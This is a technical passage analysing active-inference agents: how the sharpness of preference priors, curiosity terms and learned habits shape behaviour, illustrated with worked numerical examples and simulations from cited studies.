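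Whether the agent is fanatical in the strict sense depends on the range of its log preferences, ln C. If there are finitely many outcomes, each with non-zero probability under C, the range is finite, although it may be large. If there are infinitely many discrete outcomes, ln C is bounded above but not below. It never exceeds zero, because no probability exceeds 1, but it falls without limit, because infinitely many probabilities can sum to 1 only if they get arbitrarily close to zero.

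The ceiling rules out fanaticism about gains. If an agent is certain to get an outcome that C gives a probability of 0.01, no other outcome can be more than 4.6 nats better, so a one-in-a-million chance of any other outcome is worth at most 0.0000046 nats.

The preference prior C can't represent a wish for ever larger prizes. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) uses the St. Petersburg game to compare active inference with microeconomics. In this game, a prize starts at two dollars and doubles each time a coin lands heads, until it lands tails. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. A preference prior over all these prizes would eventually have to give larger prizes lower probabilities, because infinitely many probabilities that never decrease cannot sum to 1. The agent would therefore prefer a small prize to a large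 enough one.

The missing floor allows the reverse kind of fanaticism. An outcome with a probability of 10^−12 under C carries a penalty of 27.6 nats, and a designer can make the penalty for other outcomes as large as they like. However small a chance is, some outcome is bad enough that the agent would give up a sure benefit to avoid that chance. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, while timid ones permit passing up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B and B better than C, but A not better than C. The agent is timid about gains, and its attitude to losses is a mirror image of recklessness. Wilkinson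 (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe problems of its own, such as rankings that depend on remote events nobody can affect. These arguments are about which prospects are better, and whichever view is right, an operator may have practical reasons to avoid a machine that acts on tiny probabilities.

Suppose C gives a delivered parcel a probability of 0.9, an undelivered one 0.1, and damage to a person 10^−12. Staying put has a G of 2.30. If the robot observes outcomes directly, it will still deliver when the chance of damage is as high as 9%, because the penalty for damage is the negative logarithm of its probability in C, which is only 27.6 nats. To hold the risk below one in a million, the penalty must be about 2.2 million nats. The smallest probability that ordinary double-precision numbers can store at full precision is about 10^−308. This gives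 a penalty of 709 nats, and the robot would still accept a risk of 0.3%.

Writing the penalties directly in nats removes that limit but makes the opposite error possible. With a damage penalty of a billion nats, the robot stays put whenever the chance of damage is above about two in a billion. Any real movement probably carries more risk than that, so the robot would never deliver anything.

### Exact zeros

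A hard goal in its purest form gives one outcome a probability of 1 and every other outcome 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any policy with a chance of missing the goal has an infinite G. In the T-maze, even the correct arm produces the reward reading 98% of the time. An agent with a hard goal for that reading would give every policy an infinite score, so it couldn't rank a policy with a 2% chance of failure above one with a 98% chance.

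Lemma 14 avoids this problem because all the probabilities in C are above zero at every finite β. The agent can therefore rank its policies at each β, and the lemma concerns the policies that stay best as β grows. An agent whose C contains exact zeros from the start can't rank its policies. Neither can an agent whose designer puts all the probability on a state it can't reach, whereas a large but finite β would send the agent to the best state it can reach.

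Software usually avoids infinite scores by adding a small number to each probability before taking the logarithm. If that number is 10^−16, the penalty for missing the goal is 36.8 nats. The expected penalty is then 0.74 nats in the correct arm and 36.1 in the wrong one, so the agent can choose between them.

The floor now sets the preference precision. The agent behaves as if the goal were worth 1, every other outcome were worth 0, and β were 36.8. With a floor of 0.001, β would be 6.9. Two programs with the same nominal goal can therefore produce agents with different precisions, and someone who reads only the specification of C will not see the difference. The floor also makes all failures equally bad. If the goal is a delivered parcel, the agent treats a late delivery as being as bad as an injured pedestrian.

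### Gambles with the same average

Kuhn tests the agent's attitude to risk with a paraglider who must choose between two mountains. The first is 1 km high and can be climbed with probability 0.6, while the second is 1.5 km high and can be climbed with probability 0.4. Failure on either one ends in a chasm with a value of 0. If R is height, both options have an expected R of 0.6. Their entropies are also equal, at 0.673 nats, so G is −1.273 for both at β = 1 and the agent is indifferent.

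Changing β does not break the tie, because it multiplies two equal averages by the same number. If the second mountain were 1.6 km high, its expected R would be 0.64. At β = 100 and γ = 1, the agent would then choose it 98% of the time, accepting a 60% chance of the chasm for an average gain of 40 metres.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) defines an agent as risk-neutral if it considers only the average return, and as risk-averse if it also counts the spread of returns against an option. In Kuhn's example, subtracting the variance from the average height leaves 0.36 for the first mountain and 0.06 for the second, so an agent that did this would choose the first, safer climb. Economists usually get the same effect with a utility function that flattens out as rewards grow. If the agent's R were the square root of height, the first mountain would average 0.6 and the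 second 0.49, and a higher β would make the agent choose the first more reliably. Kuhn doubts that such personal utility functions fit the physical philosophy behind active inference, but a designer can treat them as another choice of R.

In G, "risk" means a divergence, not an aversion to gambles, and "ambiguity" means noise in the observations. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead use "ambiguity" for situations where the probabilities themselves are unknown. An agent can have low risk and low ambiguity in the sense of G while gambling on probabilities it has badly misjudged.

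### When the risk term makes an agent cautious

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) claims that minimising G promotes cautious behaviour. The risk term penalises outcomes that C makes improbable, so the agent avoids them. The agent also seeks information, which helps it estimate the risk. The paper's example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions before it starts a task.

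The claim can hold for a suitable C, although the paraglider seems to contradict it. For example, the thermostat from earlier, which prefers readings near 20 degrees, could have a bell-shaped C. Two heaters both produce readings that average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The table shows the risk of each heater, assuming that the readings also follow bell curves.

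| Standard deviation of C | Risk, steady heater | Risk, variable heater |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 196.5 |

With sharp preferences, the agent strongly favours the steady heater. It is still neutral towards R, but R now falls with the square of the error, so large errors reduce R disproportionately. With soft preferences, the agent favours the variable heater, because the risk term measures how well the predicted spread matches the spread of C. The agent is therefore cautious about temperature only if C has the right shape and is sharp enough.

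It also requires C to assign low probabilities to harmful outcomes. If a designer mistakenly gives a harmful outcome a high probability, the same term makes the agent favour it, and a higher β strengthens that preference.

If the designer omits a preference, the risk term can favour a harmful action. Suppose a robot's model includes a vase on its route, but the designer expressed no preference about it, so C gives "intact" and "broken" equal probabilities. A route that is certain to leave the vase intact has a risk of 0.693 nats for that part of the state, while a route that breaks it half the time has a risk of zero, because its prediction matches C. If the vase is missing from the model altogether, it has no effect on the score, and the robot breaks it whenever that helps the delivery.

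Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues want agents to avoid such errors by learning what people prefer. They define harm to a person as how surprising that person's observations are under their own model of the world, and sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics in which an agent prefers this harm to be low. One prior they suggest decreases exponentially with harm. Its logarithm therefore falls linearly, so one nat of certain harm has the same expected log preference as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand nats. This is the same risk neutrality as in the paraglider example. A prior that fell faster for severe harm would make the agent averse to such gambles.

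The proposal is conceptual, and the paper says that agents able to model people with different world models have yet to be developed. It also acknowledges that the agent's estimate of harm depends on its model of the person, and that understanding people doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because the same understanding would also help it manipulate them.

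## Flat preferences: curiosity, randomness and habit

When β is zero, C gives every observation the same probability. With N possible observations that probability is 1/N, so

G = ln N − information gain.

The term ln N is the same for every policy, so the agent ranks policies by information gain alone. Statisticians use the same rule in Bayesian experimental design, where the best experiment is the one with the largest expected information gain. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) equates this method with active inference without preferences. Da Costa and colleagues list the same special case in their synthesis of the discrete theory.

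An experimenter usually applies the rule to a shortlist of affordable and safe experiments, but an agent with a flat C applies it to everything it can do. Suppose the parcel robot can find out whether a parcel is fragile by reading its label or by dropping it. Either action settles a fifty-fifty question, so each yields 0.693 nats of information and the robot is indifferent between them.

Choices become random when γ is low or when several policies offer the same information. Flat preferences alone don't make them random, since the robot with flat preferences still inspected 999 times in 1,000.

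### A taste for unpredictable outcomes

Information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the state before an observation, minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards:

information gain = H[Q(s)] − E[H(Q(s|o))].

If the agent observes the state directly, no uncertainty remains afterwards, so the last term is zero. With flat preferences, G is then ln N − H[Q(s)], and the best policy is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict.

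At γ = 1, the robot that could park in a fixed bay or in a random one of four chooses the random action four times in five, because that action has an advantage of 1.39 nats. With 100 bays, it would do so 99% of the time. Even if the robot knows the odds exactly, the thousandth random parking scores as well as the first, because the robot learns each time which bay it ended up in. This counts as information even though it doesn't help predict where the next attempt will end.

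Barp and colleagues relate this case to the maximum entropy principle, under which statisticians assume no more than they know. Statisticians use the principle to describe existing uncertainty, whereas this agent acts to increase it.

When an agent's model has hidden states, the information it expects to gain from an observation depends on how the designer defines those states. Suppose a lamp switches on or off at random every second. If the model has the hidden states "on" and "off", and a camera reveals which one holds, each look at the lamp yields 0.693 nats of information about the hidden state. If the model instead has a single state, "flickering lamp", in which the camera reads on or off with equal probability, a look yields no information about the hidden state. Both models predict the readings equally well, so an operator can't tell from the quality of the predictions whether the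 agent will keep watching the lamp.

### Curiosity that runs out

An agent that also learns its model seeks information about the model's parameters, called novelty, as well as information about hidden states, which Da Costa and colleagues call salience. In a stable world, only novelty is certain to shrink with experience. Salience also runs out when the hidden state is fixed, as it did once the maze agent had read the cue, but any random change in the world renews it.

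The agent learns the likelihood A by counting how often each observation has accompanied each state. If it has counted n observations in a state, a of them of one particular kind, another of that kind would shift its beliefs about A by about

1/(2a) − 1/(2n) nats.

Averaged over K possible kinds of observation, this comes to (K − 1)/(2n). With two kinds it is 1/(2n), which determined how long exploration lasted in the experiment with history questions. The approximation is rough at first, giving 0.25 nats instead of the exact 0.19 with one count for each of two outcomes, but by 20 counts the error is small. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* gives the same explanation for the decline. The novelty term contains the inverses of the counts, so it is small after long exposure.

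The parking robot can also learn the odds of each bay by counting outcomes. After 100 random parkings, the next one is expected to provide about 0.015 nats of information about the odds, but still 1.39 nats about which bay comes up. Almost all of the action's appeal then comes from the randomness of the outcome. A designer who wants curiosity to end when the model is good enough could keep the novelty term and drop the entropy of directly observed states.

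Novelty gives an agent less reason to test its model as observations accumulate, because counts only go up. If the world changes after 1,000 observations, the agent is still confident in its old model. Da Costa and colleagues note that accumulating counts works as long as the environment stays fairly constant, and suggest that agents could regain flexibility by comparing their model with simpler versions of it.

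### A flat preference is different from no preference

A flat preference is not neutral, although a designer might give one to a variable they don't care about. In the vase example, the flat preference made the robot favour the route with a 50% chance of breaking the vase.

The planner in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference (BTAI3MF)* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022) handles such variables differently. It searches a tree of possible actions, and its designer can set preferences for some observed variables and omit others. For each omitted variable, the planner sets C equal to its own prediction under the policy in question. The risk is then the divergence of a distribution from itself, which is zero. In the vase example, both routes would have zero risk, so the vase would neither attract nor deter the robot.

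Leaving out the preference over a variable also removes the agent's curiosity about it. The table compares three sensors that each show one of two readings. An informative sensor reveals which of two equally likely states holds, a stuck one always shows the same reading, and a noisy one shows a random reading. The probabilities assume γ = 1 and a flat habit prior.

| Sensor | G, flat preference | Probability | G, no preference | Probability |
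|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Stuck | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.20 |

With a flat preference, the stuck sensor has a risk of 0.693 because its readings are less varied than C. Without a preference, that risk disappears and only ambiguity remains in G. The agent still avoids noise, but whether a clear reading is informative no longer affects its choice. Barp and colleagues compare avoiding ambiguity to the streetlight effect, in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where the answer will be clear. An agent with no preferences would look there even if it already knew the keys were elsewhere.

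In Champion and colleagues' test task, the model's observations contain no noise, so an omitted variable adds nothing to G. Most designers probably intend this when they say that a variable doesn't matter.

### When habit decides

If G is the same for every policy, the factor exp(−γG(π)) in the choice rule cancels, which leaves

P(π) = E(π)

at every γ. With flat preferences, this happens whenever the policies offer equal information, for example in a fully observed world that the agent knows well and where actions have certain effects. The maze agent reaches the same point after reading the cue. If its C is flat and its habit prior gives 0.7 to staying put, it stays with probability 0.7.

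When G differs between policies, habit and G add up on a common scale. A policy that is 100 times as probable as another under E has an advantage of 4.6 nats from habit. At γ = 1 and β = 5, an advantage of 0.5 in R gives the other policy only 2.5 nats, so the agent still favours the habitual one. An agent can therefore drift in this sense even when its preferences are far from flat.

E can be learned from the agent's own behaviour. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, had agents acquire habits by observing their own goal-directed actions. A code listing from the same year, in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, keeps one set of counts for habitual transitions between states and another for actions, and has a switch that turns habit learning off. Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*,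 apply the counting to whole policies. After each trial, the agent adds to each policy's count the probability that it has just carried out that policy. If it is certain what it did, one policy gains a full count. (Some agents learn C from experience as well, but that is a separate process.)

### Two policies and an urn

Suppose an agent has two policies with the same G, and each starts with a count of one. The agent picks a policy with probability proportional to its count, then adds one to that count. The agent is equally likely to pick either policy first. The chosen policy then has two of the three counts, so the agent picks it again with probability 2/3. If it does, it picks the same policy a third time with probability 3/4.

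Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

The probability of any particular sequence of n choices depends only on how many times each policy appears in it. If the first policy appears k times, the probability is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

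P(k choices of the first policy) = 1/(n + 1).

After n choices, the agent is equally likely to have taken the first policy any number of times from 0 to n. After 100 choices, for example, 3 times is as likely as 50 or 97. In the long run, the first policy's share of choices settles at a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so there is a 20% chance that one of the two policies ends up with more than 90% of the choices.

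The agent's behaviour settles because each new choice changes the proportions less than the one before. If the agent has taken the first policy 80 times in 100, that policy's long-run share of choices will very probably be between 0.71 and 0.87. Someone who has read the counts can therefore forecast the agent's behaviour fairly well. The original specification isn't enough for this, because two identical copies of the agent can end up with opposite habits.

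The chance that either policy accounts for more than 90% of the choices depends heavily on the starting counts. It is below one in 100,000 if each policy starts at 10, and 81% if each starts at 0.1. A designer can also avoid the problem by holding E fixed.

The example simplifies the published schemes in several ways:

- It assumes that the agent samples its choices, as in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*. An agent that always takes the most probable action would repeat its first choice for ever.
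- It uses the counts themselves as odds. Chen and colleagues instead use the expected logarithm of the policy's probability, which favours the leader more strongly at first. After one choice, the chance of repeating it is 0.73 instead of 0.67, and the chance that one policy takes more than 90% rises from 20% to roughly 40%.
- It assumes that the agent knows which policy it carried out. If it is unsure, it splits the count, and habits form more slowly.
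- It keeps G exactly equal. If one policy has a lasting advantage, its share tends to 1 however small the advantage is.

The last assumption is the most fragile, but how quickly the better policy comes to dominate depends on the size of its advantage. If γ times the difference in G is 0.693, an agent with a fixed, flat E chooses the better policy two-thirds of the time. With learned counts, that policy's share usually passes 90% within a few hundred choices. If the difference is 0.1, reaching 90% can take around a billion choices, so early luck still matters over any realistic lifetime. Habit learning can therefore turn a mild preference into near-uniform behaviour or preserve a pattern that arose by chance.

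### Habits in a simulated maze

Chen and colleagues simulate a case in which preferences train the habit. A mouse moves through a maze that forks twice and has four end points, one of which holds a reward. The mouse has seven policies: four lead to the end points, two stop at an intermediate point and one stays at the start. Cues at the forks point towards the reward.

One mouse trained with the reward always at one of the two left-hand ends, and another trained with the reward at any of the four ends. Each had eight trials a day for 32 days, with cues that were right 99% of the time. Between days, a step that Chen and colleagues liken to sleep compared versions of the habit prior, each with a higher count for one policy and lower counts for the others. It then averaged these versions, weighted by the evidence.

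The counts stabilised within about ten days. The first mouse, the "specialist", ended with about 32 for each of the two useful policies and 7 for each of the others. The "generalist" had about 25 for the four useful policies and 11 for the rest. Plain counting would have added 256 counts over the training, so the nightly step also kept habits from becoming fixed, as they do in the urn.

In the tests, the cues were right only 65% of the time and the mice stopped learning. Chen and colleagues ran 512 trials for each mouse in each maze and included an untrained mouse with a flat habit prior.

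| Reward location | Specialist | Generalist | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ends only | 89% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Any end | 46% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Right ends only | 1 trial in 512 | about 60% | about 60% |

All three mice wanted the reward equally, so the specialist's failure on the right doesn't come from weak preferences. A ratio of 32 to 7 gives the habitual side an advantage of only about 1.5 nats. But weak cues make the expected scores of left and right nearly equal, and Chen and colleagues describe an agent that selects the action it considers most likely, so a modest habit can decide almost every trial. They identify unclear cues as a main condition for habits to matter. This fits the choice rule, in which habit determines the choice when G differs little between the actions, whether because C is flat or because the evidence is poor.

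The set-up favours the habit in one respect, because the mice didn't learn during the tests. The results therefore do not show how quickly the specialist would have recovered. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, list related earlier simulations of reversal learning, where the rewarded choice switches, and of devaluation, where the reward loses its worth after training. Devaluation separates habit from planning because a change to C alters G immediately but leaves E unchanged.

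### A deep agent that pressed one key

An agent can also repeat one action because of a fault in its curiosity. Champion, Grześ and colleagues, in *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2024), built an active-inference agent from neural networks and trained it on dSprites, a task with images of simple shapes. The agent moves each shape up, down, left or right, and should bring squares to the bottom-left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right.

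The agent has an encoder that infers hidden states from images, a decoder that reconstructs the images, a transition network that predicts the next state and a critic that predicts G for each action. Champion and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical agent whose critic predicted only reward. After 500,000 training steps, the reward-only agent solved the task under two of three rules for selecting actions, while the agent minimising G failed under all three. The agent minimising G chose "down" almost exclusively, and the entropy of its distribution over actions quickly fell to zero.

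The term meant to measure information gain caused this. In the code, the term is the divergence between the state that the transition network predicts and the state that the encoder infers from the next image, and it is added to G. Because the agent minimises G, it favours actions whose outcomes match its predictions, whereas genuine information gain would have the opposite effect. Habit and flat preferences were not the cause, since the agent had no habit prior and its preferences favoured the correct corners.

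Repeating one action helps make the world predictable. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the transition network made confident predictions only about the effects of "down", which suggests that the agent had gathered too little data on the other moves. The agent settled on "down" because of the reward. Always moving down earns zero on average, because the shape crosses the bottom edge on the correct side as often as on the wrong one, while repeating any other action leads to a penalty of −1 when the trial runs out of time.

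Champion and colleagues trace the term to a formula in Parr and Friston, which averages the logarithm of P(s|o)/Q(s), where Q(s) is the state predicted under a policy. This average is the information gain if P(s|o) is computed with Q(s) as its prior, but it can be negative if P(s|o) uses a different prior. For example, if an observation reveals nothing, the predicted state is 50/50 and the prior is 90/10, the true information gain is zero but the formula gives −0.51 nats. Moving the prior closer to the prediction raises the formula's value even though the agent learns nothing. Champion and colleagues found the same pattern in their numerical tests.

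The failure is therefore evidence against a common implementation of G, but it provides little evidence about G itself. Champion, Grześ and Bowman's branching-time planner, which minimises risk plus ambiguity, completely solved a simplified version of the same task, using the shape's type and position instead of images. Another deep agent that Champion and colleagues review also solves dSprites, although they question the derivation of its score. They conclude that the right form of the information term for deep agents is still an open question.

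Sharper preferences masked the fault. The coefficient on the agent's reward plays the role of β. With a larger critic network, raising it from 1 to 1,000 increased the score of the agent minimising G from 0.09 to 0.94 (a perfect score is 1). In a separate test, agents first trained on reward alone for 200,000 steps. Adding 1% of the faulty term, which gives reward the same relative weight as a coefficient of 100, was then enough to cut their reward drastically.

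## Simulations comparing soft and hard goals

The proof that a sharp enough preference makes an agent a maximiser assumes that the agent already knows where its actions lead. Torresan and colleagues studied agents that had to learn this while pursuing a goal. Each agent started in the top left corner of an empty three-by-three grid, and its goal was the bottom right corner. It could always see which tile it was on, and every move had a fixed result, but at first it didn't know what the four moves did.

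Each episode lasted five time steps, which allowed four moves, so the agent had 4⁴ = 256 policies to compare. Only six reached the goal, because reaching it took two moves right and two moves down, in any order.

Half the agents had a hard goal on a single tile, and the other half had a soft goal that gave each tile a probability based on its distance in moves from the target. Some agents also had goal shaping, in which the designer writes a separate preference prior for each time step. Their target tiles, one for each move, formed a path to the far corner. Agents without shaping had the far corner as their target at every step, including the first three moves, when they could not yet have reached it.

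Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Goal | Shaping | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Most learning was over by episode 17, but some agents still failed in several later episodes |
| Soft | No | Success fell sharply near episode 50 and soon recovered; agents were at the goal 15% of the time |
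| Hard | No | Success fell less sharply near episode 50; agents were at the goal 14.2% of the time |

The percentages in the last two rows are apparently shares of time steps. An agent can be at the goal for at most one step in five, or 20% of the time, so the agents probably succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes. The difference is about 80 episodes out of 2,000 for each kind of agent. Episodes from the same agent are not independent, since one wrong belief about a move can make several in a row fail, so the result is weak evidence that soft goals work better without shaping.

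Shaping had a much clearer effect. Agents with hard goals were perfectly reliable when the designer also specified the route, but succeeded in roughly seven out of ten episodes when the designer specified only the destination. A sharp preference was therefore not enough to make these agents predictable.

### Why an untried policy can look better than a successful one

Torresan and colleagues traced the failures to the risk term in G. For example, suppose C gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. An agent that knows a successful route can predict exactly where it will be after each move, so the risk of each move is −ln C for the predicted tile. The first three moves end on tiles other than the goal and add 4.61 nats each. The last move reaches the goal and adds 0.08, for a total of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9 nats.

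Suppose the agent has never tried a particular policy and considers all nine tiles equally likely after every move. The average of −ln C over the nine tiles is 4.103 nats. The risk term subtracts the entropy of the prediction, ln 9 or 2.197 nats, leaving 1.906 per move. The total over four moves is 7.6 nats, which is 6.3 lower than for the successful policy. If G alone determined the policy probabilities, the agent would consider the untried policy over 500 times as probable as the successful one at γ = 1. A policy that the agent knows will never touch the goal has a total of 18.4 nats, so the agent does avoid failures it is sure about.

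The parking robot preferred a random bay for a similar reason, but its world was random, whereas these agents' moves have fixed results and their predictions are spread out only because they don't know those results. The entropy affects the score in the same way in both cases. The score for these agents also counts some of the entropy twice, because a separate novelty term covers what they would learn about their moves, and the entropy of the prediction already includes that information.

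Even partial ignorance can make a policy's penalty lower than the successful route's. For example, the penalty is 10.3 if the agent knows that the policy's first move leads to an ordinary tile but knows nothing about the other three moves.

This may also explain why performance got worse after improving. At first, all policies are about equally uncertain, so none benefits from being unfamiliar. As the agent learns a route, that route's score worsens, rising from 7.6 towards 13.9, while the score of an untried policy stays the same. In the simulations, risk rose for about the first 60 episodes, and success fell near episode 50. Torresan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the entropy removed, so their explanation depends on how well the scores match the behaviour.

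The attraction fades because an agent that tries one of these policies learns where it leads. The probabilities of some failing policies declined from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the novelty terms. The agent would still explore in this way if its designer set novelty to zero, which the designer might not expect.

Goal shaping with a hard goal removes the problem. Every move on the known route then lands on the target for that step, and the penalty is 0.08 per move, or 0.33 in total. An untried policy still has a penalty of 7.6.

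### Whether softer goals reduce the effect

Torresan and colleagues suggest that soft goals limit the appeal of unfamiliar policies when there is no shaping. We can test this in the example by making C proportional to exp(−distance to the target). For the last row of the table, we assume that the targets run along the top edge of the grid and then down the right side.

| Preferences | Cost of the known route | Cost of an untried policy |
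|---|---|---|
| Hard goal, no shaping | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Soft goal, no shaping | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Hard goal, shaping | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Soft goal, shaping | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Without shaping, softening the goal lowers both costs but slightly widens the gap, to 6.8 nats. The claim therefore fails in this example, though a soft prior with another shape could give a different result.

The known route has the lower cost only with a hard goal and shaping, the only combination that succeeded in every episode after the first few. The last row helps explain why agents with soft goals and shaping lapsed. An agent that knows where it will be makes a prediction with a single peak, which can never match a C spread over several tiles. In the simulations, the risk of every policy for these agents settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear separation between success and failure.

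For an agent without shaping, let C be proportional to exp(βR), so that a higher β means a sharper preference. Over four moves, the untried policy gains 4 ln 9 = 8.79 nats from entropy, and the known route gains β times its advantage in expected R. If R is minus the distance to the goal, that advantage is 2, so the agent prefers the known route once β exceeds 4.4. If R is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, expected R is 1 for the known route and 4/9 for the untried policy, so β must exceed 15.8. The prior with 0.92 on the goal falls short of this second threshold, with a β of only ln 92, or 4.5. Under both definitions of R, removing the effect requires a sharper preference, not a softer one.

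The experiment can't isolate the effect of sharpness, because switching between soft and hard goals changes R as well as β. A soft goal based on distance rewards the agent for getting closer, while a hard goal gives no credit for a near miss. Torresan and colleagues compare the two to the dense and sparse reward signals of reinforcement learning. To isolate sharpness, the experiment would have to keep R fixed and vary only β.

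The required β also depends on the size of the grid. On a six-by-six grid, the shortest route takes ten moves, and an untried policy gains up to 10 ln 36 = 35.8 nats from entropy. With R equal to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, β must then exceed 49.6. Software that represents a hard goal with a floor of 10^−16 has an effective β of 36.8, which is enough on the nine-tile grid but not on the larger one. A nine-tile simulation can still reveal a mechanism like this one.

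### Acting well without a good plan

The agents without shaping often gave failing policies higher probabilities than successful ones, yet still reached the goal in most episodes, partly because they also took variational free energy (F) into account. These agents had no record of their past actions, so they had to infer from their observations which policy they were carrying out. Policies with uncertain outcomes have a high F, which lowers their probability and partly offsets their low expected free energy (G).

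The rule for choosing actions helped more. The agents took the move with the largest total probability across all policies. Three of the six successful policies begin with a move right and three with a move down, so the totals can favour a correct move even if the most probable policy begins with a wrong one. In agents without shaping, "right" and "down" had nearly equal totals at the first step. The wrong moves gained probability in cycles, and an agent failed when one of them had a slightly larger total.

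Torresan and colleagues note that only this rule kept these agents from failing completely. It also makes the agents harder to predict from their internal states. An operator who looked up an agent's most probable policy would often find one that misses the goal, and would wrongly expect the agent to fail. To predict what the agent will do, the operator would need the totals for each move, and when these are close, a small error in them can change the prediction.

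Shaped agents settled on one of the six successful policies and used it for the rest of the experiment. An operator could easily predict their route, but the agents learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues measured this learning by the divergence between the learned and true results of each move. Unshaped agents made more mistakes, but they discovered all six routes and ended up knowing the results of moves better overall.

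Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge might help if an obstacle blocked one of the routes, but they did not test this. A shaped agent would then have a further disadvantage, because its designer's targets would still lie on the blocked path. Shaping also requires a designer who knows a good path in advance, which is easy on nine tiles but often impossible in tasks that need a learning agent.

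### Changing the strength of a preference

Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, directly varied the strength of an agent's preference for reward. The agent with an imprecise preference explored more, but found the reward less often and collected less of it. Its beliefs about which observations go with which states also moved further from their starting values. The formula for G predicts this trade-off. The larger changes in belief show that the agent learned more from its experience, but they don't by themselves show that it ended up with a more accurate model.

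*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* (2023) simulates an agent whose desire for reward and strength of curiosity are set separately. The agent chooses repeatedly between a left option that never yields a reward and a right option that yields a reward half the time. The desire parameter, P_o, ranges from 0.5 (no desire) to 0.99 (strong desire). If P_o is the probability that C assigns to a reward, then a reward is worth the same as no reward at 0.5 and 4.6 nats more at 0.99. The curiosity parameter, c, multiplies the value of information.

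With a strong desire for reward and no curiosity, the agent preferred the right-hand option. With no desire for reward and high curiosity, it also preferred that option, because its outcomes were uncertain. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell which agent wanted the reward. If the left-hand option always gave the reward, their choices should differ, since the reward-seeking agent would go left and the curious agent would have no reason to.

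At c = −10, information counted against an option, and the agent kept repeating whichever option it had picked first. Its first choice determined its later ones, although it looked committed to a goal. Rigid-looking behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a sharp preference.

Researchers can estimate these weights from human choices. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) fits an active-inference model to people's choices between a safe and a risky option. The model has separate weights for reducing novelty, learning the hidden state and obtaining reward. Increasing all three in the same proportion is equivalent to raising γ, whereas increasing only the reward weight is equivalent to raising β.

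### What happens when curiosity is missing

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a rat choosing between a safe arm and a risky one, keeping its preferences fixed while changing its curiosity and randomness. One simulation still shows how a very sharp preference could affect an agent that has to learn.

As before, the safe arm was worth 2 and the risky arm gave 4 or −2, but now the better outcome came up 75% of the time, so the risky arm was the better choice, worth 2.5 on average. The rat started out assuming even odds, which made the risky arm seem worth only 1. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then removed the rat's curiosity about the odds. At an expected γ of 8, the rat stayed with the safe arm and never discovered its mistake. At an expected γ of 1/8, its choices were random enough to take it into the risky arm, and it eventually developed a weak preference for that arm.

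Multiplying all the log preferences by a high β would have nearly the same effect as removing curiosity, because the apparent loss from trying the risky arm would outweigh the value of learning the odds. If the rat chose by preferences alone, with γ = 1, its chance of trying the risky arm on the first trial would be 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. At β = 5, it would need about 150 trials on average to try the arm once, and the experiment had only 32. At β = 20, it would need nearly half a billion, so in practice the agent would maximise reward according to its beliefs and never collect the evidence that would correct them.

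In another version of the task, the risky arm gave a reward 75% of the time in one context and 25% in the other, and the rat could read a cue that revealed the context. When the context changed at random from trial to trial, the rat read the cue almost every time. When the context stayed the same, the rat stopped reading the cue after about a third of the experiment and went straight to the risky arm. The log preferences were the same in both cases, so an operator who knew only the preference precision could not have predicted how often the rat would read the cue.

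The type of curiosity also affects behaviour. Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared a simulated rat that sought information only about hidden states with one that sought it only about the odds. Without a cue, the first rat always chose the safe arm, even when the risky arm gave a reward 85% of the time, because it had no hidden state to investigate and avoided the risky arm's ambiguous outcomes. The second rat quickly learned to prefer the risky arm. When the context changed at random and a cue was available, the first rat did better, because nothing learned about the odds in one trial would apply to the next.

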